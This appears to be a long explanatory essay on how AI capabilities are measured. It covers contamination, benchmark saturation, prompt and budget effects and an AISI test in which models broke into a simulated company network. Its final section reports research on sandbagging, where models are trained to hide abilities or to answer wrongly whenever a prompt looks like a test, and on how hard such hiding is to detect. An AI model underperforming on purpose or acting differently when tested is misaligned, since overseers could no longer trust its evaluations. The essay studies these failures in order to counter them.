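The label 0324 refers to the model's release on 24 March 2025, eight months after its cutoff. Testers can't determine the cutoff from a model's outputs, so this design depends on the developer to state it correctly and to mention any newer text used in fine-tuning. The design also needs a steady supply of new questions. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), LiveCodeBench's latest release ends in April 2025, so none of its problems are new to a model trained on later text. Two other programming benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live,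 still add tasks.

Forecasting questions suit this design because no answer exists to leak before the event. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared large models that run on companies' servers with models that run on a user's own computer. The large models led by 35.8% overall but by only 8.9% on questions about events after the training cutoffs, which suggests that much of their lead came from recalling outcomes in their training data. Google's Gemini models gave more extreme probabilities when the outcome could have been in their training data. Anthropic's models gained about as much accuracy in those cases without giving more extreme probabilities, so a tester couldn't have used their confidence to detect recall.

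### Private questions and saturation

Testers can also keep their questions secret, as Zhang and colleagues initially did with GSM1k, but this protects a test only partly. To test a commercial model, the GSM1k team had to send the questions to the developer's servers, so they held back some extra problems in case the rest leaked that way. A private test can also enter the training data of the company that owns it, as Cursor's accident with its own benchmark showed. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faulty questions.

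One study seems to suggest that secrecy makes little difference. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. They measured it with

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

S approaches 1 as the top scores converge. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and private tests were about as saturated as public ones.

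The total of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 10,000 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which makes the gap clear and S almost zero. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. The standard error then becomes 4 points and S rises to 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. Under the usual formula, their ranking changes little, but most benchmarks move to a different category.

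The comparison of private and public tests is even weaker, because only 4 of the 60 tests were private. If private tests saturate at the same rate as the whole group, there is about a 7% chance that none of the four would be saturated. So even finding no saturated private tests would have been inconclusive evidence that keeping tests private helps.

Saturation also doesn't measure memorisation. The best models may score alike on a private test because they have all learned the skill, and on a public test because they have all learned either the skill or the answers. On either kind of test, they may also score alike because they all fail the same hard questions. Public and private tests can therefore be equally saturated whether the models have memorised many of the public answers or none.

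Saturation probably does involve memory on SWE-bench Verified, the public programming test with many faulty tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the best score by September 2026 was 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks. The top model failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found seriously faulty. Unless the reviewers were far too strict or somebody had repaired the tasks, the model must often have guessed or remembered requirements that the tasks didn't state.

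### Predicting where a model will fail

A tester who writes new questions still has to decide which ones to write. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose theirs by considering that language models are trained to predict the next word in text largely from the internet. They expected models to do better on tasks and answers that are common in such text, even when how common they are makes no difference to the logic of the task.

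Shift ciphers are a good test of this idea. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Internet users have long hidden spoilers and puzzle answers with a shift of 13, while other shifts are rare. A program that followed the rule would decode every shift equally well. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better with the common shift than with rare ones, and better when the hidden message was a likely sentence than an unlikely string of words. A tester who tried only a shift of 13 would have overestimated the models' ability to decode shift ciphers.

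McCoy and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, which tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. On rare versions of common tasks, o1 did much better than earlier models. But it was still more accurate, and needed less written reasoning, when the task or the answer was common.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) similarly tested newer models on competition mathematics presented in distorted text and unusual encodings. Scores for two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by an average of 53% and 47%, while scores for most closed models fell much less. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with a drop of 52%. The paper attributes this to safety training that led the model to treat strange-looking text as an attack. If so, many of its failures weren't attempts at the mathematics, and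 Harding and Sharadin's method would exclude them.

These experiments support the view that testers should know how developers trained a model. Knowing this helped researchers decide where to look for failures and explain Claude's unexpected result. But McCoy and colleagues needed to know only that models learn to predict internet text, which is public knowledge, and they confirmed their predictions by looking at outputs.

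### Unpublished physics problems

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 research problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it.

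The agents worked without hints and had one attempt at the whole set, first with web access and then without it.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. A score of 49 out of 50 in a single run is consistent with a true success rate of about 89% to almost 100% on such problems.

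Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools while preparing their solutions. The researchers at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong for disagreeing with the answer key. In all but one of those cases, the experts then found a mistake in their own solution, and Astra's answer was right. A leak wouldn't explain those answers, because a model that had memorised the contributors' solutions would have repeated their mistakes.

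Memory still helped by supplying formulas. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from published papers, yet most agents did nearly as well without web access, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Physicists also rely on remembered formulas, and the problems tested whether an agent could adapt them. Gemini and GLM failed to do so on the black hole problem, where they used the published formulas for five dimensions without changing them for four. Astra didn't make this mistake, which is the kind that a slightly altered question can expose.

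### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

An AI system can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. But testers have to be sure that the problem is unsolved, since some of the Erdős problems that AI supposedly solved in 2025 already had published solutions. There is no such doubt about two famous results from the autumn of 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis said that every method takes exponential time in the worst case, at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation. It came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential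 Time Refutation* (2026), and researchers found simpler proofs within days.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

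The systems could not have memorised the answer in either case. They may have used techniques they had read about, as mathematicians do, but they combined them into something new. Anyone can also check that a proof is correct without knowing how the model was trained. The output is therefore enough to show that an AI system can produce original results of this importance.

### What a proof doesn't record

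You can't tell from the finished proof how much people helped. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation with no human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its proof, so Claude can't have copied it. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas of their method were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

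These statements are useful because they come from people who were in a position to know, but "minimal" help is still some help. An expert can help a great deal by suggesting a promising approach or by telling a model which of its failed attempts came closest. Simplifying a proof also makes it harder for readers to judge what the model originally produced. People who don't know the subject are less likely to give accidental hints in their prompts, and Chandra and colleagues note that people without formal mathematical training have prompted agents to solve some open problems.

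A proof also doesn't show how many attempts it took. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. In mathematics this may not matter much, because a computer can check the attempts and discard the failures. But a doctor who can't tell which of 300 diagnoses is right would get little use from such a system. Terence Tao's warning that contest results depend on the conditions applies here too.

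Readers also cannot tell how many other problems the system failed to solve. A company whose system solved 10 open problems may have tried it on 12 or 1,000, and only the total would show how likely it is to solve the next one. TheoPhysEval is a better basis for predicting this, despite its easier problems, because it reports the cost and the result for every problem on a fixed list. Companies could do the same for open problems by listing in advance the ones they intend to try, then publishing the failures, the number of attempts and the computing cost.

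## Experiments that change the prompt, the tools and the computing budget

Even when a question is new, the score depends partly on how the tester asks it. In the earlier example, the prompt brought out a skill in only 40% of the models that had it, so a wrong answer was weak evidence that a model lacked the skill. Researchers can measure such effects by testing the same model on the same questions and changing only the wording, the tools or the computing budget.

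### Layout and scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a program that lays out the same prompt in many equivalent ways. One version might put a colon after "Passage" and "Answer", and another might use capitals, different spacing or a line break. They tested these layouts on 53 tasks with several models of the time. The largest gap between two layouts was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 points. Gaps remained with larger models and extra solved examples.

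Changing a prompt's layout can change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with another layout. Giving both models the same layout doesn't solve this, because a layout that suits one model may not suit the other.

The scoring software may cause much of this variation. On many multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer. Sclar and colleagues got their main results this way too. On other tests, the software looks for an exact string and marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and had another language model judge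 whether each answer meant the same as the official one.

Under the older scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, and the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, scores were steady across prompts even without a judge, because the scoring software could recognise equivalent formulas.

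Average scores can stay steady while individual answers change. When people marked a sample of answers by hand, they found that on 27% of the questions the model was right with some prompts and wrong with others. These changes mostly cancelled out in the total, but a tester who concludes from one wrong answer that a model lacks a piece of knowledge could easily be mistaken.

Later studies also attribute much of the effect to scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models and found that differences in accuracy between formats largely depended on whether the software could extract an answer. But some models reason worse when they have to write in a strict format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a comparison by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick in which this mainly affected models with public weights, while most closed models lost little or nothing.

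### Rewording the question

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much greater sensitivity to wording in *The Wording Effect*. Rigid answer matching can't explain this result, because they used a language model to judge the answers. They tested eight open models with 7 billion to 34 billion weights on an average of 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording and 99.2% in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version, including the original.

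The 38.2% sounds worse than it is, and it is a poor guide to how the model does on a typical wording. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 21 versions of a problem would solve all 21 only 34% of the time. Thakur and colleagues also relied on a language model to check that each rewording kept the same answer, without comparing its decisions with human judgement. In their main example, Phi-4 replies that it lacks the information to add up the thickness of four books. The abridged rewording they print leaves out the measurements, so readers can't tell whether Phi-4 was wrong.

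*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that prompts made almost no difference to the strongest models. Ku tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts. One asked for the answer, one described an expert's method in detail, and one told the model to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively. Switching off the reasoning phase, by contrast, lowered scores by up to 8 points. Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to help, and these older questions may have been in the models' training data.

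Small differences still matter if a claim depends on an exact score. On a newer test of 77 questions, Kimi K2 Thinking got every question right with the plain prompt but missed three when it had to reply with a single letter. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the model is probably about equally good either way, but it got a perfect score in only one of the two set-ups.

The layout and wording of prompts therefore seem to affect the average scores of strong models much less than they did in 2023, though smaller open models are still sensitive to them. One likely reason is that testers once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, while developers now train models to reason that way unprompted. How long a model is allowed to reason and what tools it can use have become more important.

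### Tools and other cheap additions

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such additions by how much extra training would have had the same effect. Suppose a developer trained a model with an amount of computing C, and it reaches a certain score with a new tool. If a model without the tool would have to be trained with C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

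Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. On these tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training computing would have. It used about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Adding a few solved examples to a prompt, which needed no training, improved results on one benchmark as much as increasing training computing more than 26-fold.

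Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also limited to particular tasks; a calculator, for example, doesn't help a model translate. But most of the additions they studied gave a gain above 5, so testing a model without them can badly understate what its users will be able to do with it. The researchers suggest that developers leave a safety margin for improvements that nobody has invented yet.

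### One model with two budgets

*More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how the computing budget affects performance on hacking tasks. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

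A tester with a budget of 2.5 million tokens would have found that the model couldn't reliably do a two-hour task, although it could with 50 million. Longer tasks generally take more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. The budget also affects estimates of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it at the larger budget.

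The benefit of extra computing varies. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks, first raising the token limit and then splitting the largest budget among ten shorter attempts. The last two columns of the table use the same total budget and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | Increase in token limit | Gain in points | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in any of ten short attempts |
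|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

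The gains in programming were small partly because the usual token limits were already large. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, where "solved" means scoring above a median mark, a longer attempt hardly helped but ten separate attempts helped a great deal, so a tester who raised only the token limit would have thought that the models could do no better.

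These scores credit a model with its best answer, which helps users only if they can recognise it. Similarly, letting models answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly raised scores by 25 points if the software told them whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points if it didn't. A programmer can often get such feedback by running the code, but someone asking an open research question usually can't.

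### Tao's olympiad team

In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao used the International Mathematical Olympiad to explain why an AI system doesn't have a single level of ability. Each country sends six students, who work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours a day to solve three problems. Tao imagined ways the team leader could change these rules. The leader could give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions in an easier form, let them use the internet and proof-checking software, or have all six work together. The leader could also steer them away from dead ends, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough.

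Tao argued that a team that couldn't win a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under some of these, even though the students would still have written every solution. If each of the six students has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, and the leader can recognise a correct solution and submits the best of the six, the team has an 88% chance of submitting a correct one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal olympiad scores that month. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an experimental model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, with three former medallists grading the proofs. Google DeepMind's model had extra thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general hints, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.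 Students also study old solutions and get advice from coaches, but they can't take notes into the exam. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes a test of models that were already public, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem in a "best-of-4 setting".

Tao's argument rules out ranking two models, or a model and a student, that competed under different rules. It doesn't make any of these results false, since a company that can afford many attempts and has a way to pick the best one does have a more capable system. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) proposes that someone outside the companies should set the conditions and publish them. It adds that the exam changes so much from year to year that comparing this year's models with last year's would still be nearly impossible.

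### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Unfavourable conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10.

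The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The Apple researchers concluded that these models face a basic limit on reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the longest solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, and the limit in Apple's tests was 64,000. He also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. Apple still scored the models as failing these puzzles. In a few informal trials, Lawsen asked models for a short program that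 would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it correctly.

Lawsen's objections explain only part of the collapse. A solution for 10 disks needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, but the models were already failing at that size. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests later that summer. Once they removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Lawsen's program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because it appears in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it.

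A small, constant error rate per move can make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger, so a collapse doesn't have to mean that reasoning stops working at a certain size. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 88% of 7-disk puzzles, 36% of 10-disk puzzles and under 2% of 12-disk puzzles. Apple's result still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions without tools. This matters to anyone who wants a model to carry out hundreds of unchecked steps, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't reason.

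### A network attack and its conditions

AISI described the conditions of a test much more fully in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), which reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that there were 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate of about 78% or higher under the same conditions.

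Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions. Several of them limit what the result says about real companies:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but not what an ordinary user could get them to do.
- Automatic protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI system was watching for an attack and responding to it.
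- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- The network was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, as most organisations do.

AISI's test shows that, without human help, the models can get through a hardened network if they start from a favourable position and nobody responds to the attack. This is a strong claim, though narrower than "AI can break into a well-defended company". As with a checked proof, readers can accept the narrower claim without knowing how OpenAI trained the models. To extend it to a company with a security team, AISI would have to add defenders and run the test again.

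The conditions could also make the models look weaker than they are. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168, so a serious attacker could afford to spend far more.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at the same network, even though no one was defending it and the router contained a mistake. Such favourable conditions make a success less impressive, but they make Sol's failure more informative, because Sol would probably do no better against an alert security team, at least with the same scaffold and budget.

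### When a failure supports a claim of inability

A failure is evidence of inability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. The tester first has to confirm that the task has a solution and that the scoring software would recognise it. The River Crossing and Gemma-2 examples show why this check is necessary. The model also needs the tools and time that a real user could give it.

The transcript can show whether a model failed because its token budget was too small. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, about 39% of the failed attempts on TerminalBench ended because the model ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% did, and in almost all the others the model had started repeating the same answer. More tokens probably wouldn't help a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer, but they might help one that the software cut off.

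A tester can also check whether the score is still rising. A note from the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is good enough when spending more hardly changes it. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate is the number of percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the trend continued. A rate below 1 counts as a plateau. A model that scores 59% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million has a growth rate of 3.3, so its score at 10 million is only a lower bound on what it can do.

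By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score on The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network attack with 32 steps and a limit of 100 million tokens. This is fairly good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 couldn't have finished the attack with that scaffold at any realistic budget. A different scaffold might have changed the result, just as making ten separate attempts did on HealthBench. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that testers can't tell from a pass rate alone how much performance would improve with further engineering.

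Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts at a task under each condition. A model with a 45% chance of success would fail all five about 5% of the time, so five failures rule out reliable success but not occasional success. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for a hospital that needs a system to work nearly every time.

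To support a claim that a model can't do a task, a tester therefore needs to report the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, and how the score changed as the tester improved the scaffold and increased the budget and attempts. The claim also assumes that the model was trying. If the model may have been withholding an ability, more tokens and better tools may not reveal it, and the tester may have to fine-tune the model to find out.

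## Experiments with models made to hide what they can do

To find out which elicitation methods can recover a hidden ability, researchers train models to do badly on purpose. They build in a way to switch its full ability back on, so they know what it can do and can judge each elicitation method by how much it recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) / (full score − score while hiding)

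If a model scores 30% while hiding its ability and 80% when it isn't, a method that raises its score to 75% has recovered 90% of the gap.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model when it didn't. They did this with models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code. Then they tried to restore the skills without the password.

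On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer gives the model little to learn from. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

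Training worked less well with poor examples. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their full ability, however many answers they trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions drawn from such tests.

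If nobody can write good examples but software can check answers, a tester can use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming skill. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked models solved so few problems that there were few correct answers to reward. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and then trained on the best 64. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 47% chance of producing any success in a round of that size.

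The researchers added most of these locks by fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to remove. In a small experiment with a toy task, they instead built the lock in from the start of training. Those models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tested elicitation methods under harder conditions in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some of their models had a second protection, circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it works on a protected topic. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for programming. It also reports that steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to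 the model's internal activity as it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

Le and colleagues then showed that a different internal adjustment does work on many of these models. They recorded a model's internal activity h while it was answering honestly and while it was hiding, and found the direction v that best separated the two. Then they replaced the activity along that direction with its honest value t:

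new h = h − (h · v)v + tv

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. In one small model, the value along v was −28 when the model was hiding its ability and 68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then jumped. Smaller pushes had almost no effect, which explains why simple steering failed.

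The method failed on circuit-broken models. It also needs recordings of the model's internal activity while it answers honestly, which a tester may not have for a released model suspected of hiding what it can do. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a way to estimate that activity from a few correct answers, though the tester still needs access to the model's internals.

A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But the direction differed depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model hide its abilities, and a direction that worked for one of these didn't work for another. A tester who knew how a model was made to underperform would therefore know much better which direction to look for.

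Some hiding is easy to spot from outputs. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 85% to 4%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have been able to identify many of the correct answers to avoid them. A score at or above the guessing rate wouldn't reveal hiding in this way.

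### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell which models were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. The researchers came from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. A blue team then had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging. It had the models' weights and test results but didn't know how the red team had trained them.

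In an easier practice game, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones. The final game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for the honest ones.

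| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules for winning probably made its estimates more extreme than its real beliefs. Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time.

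Reading transcripts sometimes led the team to miss hidden abilities and sometimes to suspect them where there were none. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. An AI tool that analysed Baobab's argued that a score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half, as if the model were trying to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the small model the team used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected more of it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. One line from the development record about the extra layers would have explained those failures.

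Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried solved examples and 16 system prompts, including some that shouldn't have helped, such as Bible verses. These methods often raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbagging models', and Cedar gained less than Yew.

The internal method used probes, simple detectors trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements by a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, which was the best evidence available in the first phase. But harmless quirks in other models also caused high readings, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

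Fine-tuning restored performance much better. The team trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password had raised the score by only 13 points, so a large part of the gain from fine-tuning wasn't the ability the red team had hidden.

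Training also raised the scores of honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the team remained suspicious of it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the example. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which tends to inflate gains for both honest and sandbagging models.

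A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. But the reason for the increase often doesn't matter for a claim about what the model can do. If Baobab scores 10 points higher after seeing one example, its earlier score understated its ability. The tic-tac-toe result is an exception because the example contained the answer.

The training example also had to come from the right task. Fine-tuning Cedar on one test usually restored its performance on others, but this didn't work for Oak, which was hiding only one skill. Training Cedar or Oak to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help.

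### Changing attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. They told four models to answer questions correctly, then gave them a reason to answer wrongly, and measured which heads' activity varied together. In all four models, the activity of heads in the same group varied together less closely when the model answered wrongly on purpose.

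Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered some of the hidden performance, more than switching off random heads did. It lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 points. The researchers then fine-tuned small adjustments to those heads alone and compared this with other methods on two password-locked versions of the model Mistral.

| Method | Accuracy, base version | Accuracy, instruction-tuned version |
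|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning only the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |

Fine-tuning the selected heads did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but putting five solved examples in the prompt did about as well or better. This result is almost the reverse of the one in the auditing game, where prompting was unreliable and training on one example was enough.

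One likely reason is the kind of example used in training. Taylor and colleagues trained on a full worked transcript from the test in question. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their examples from a set of 400 multiple-choice questions, and Greenblatt and colleagues had also needed many examples for that format. Accuracy on the base version also typically varied by about 17 points between runs of ordinary fine-tuning. A tester who fine-tunes a model once on a few multiple-choice answers and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the model has no hidden ability.

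### Hubinger's case for fine-tuning

In 2023, before these experiments, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that fine-tuning could make capability tests trustworthy. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he separates tests of whether a model could do something if it tried from tests of whether it would try, and asks what a tester has to assume for each kind to work.

If the tester only asks questions, a model that recognises the test can give whatever answers serve its goals. The tester has to assume the model isn't doing this, an assumption Hubinger thinks will be hard to justify for advanced models. Fine-tuning the model on the task makes it harder for the model to hide its ability, because training keeps changing the model until it stops giving wrong answers.

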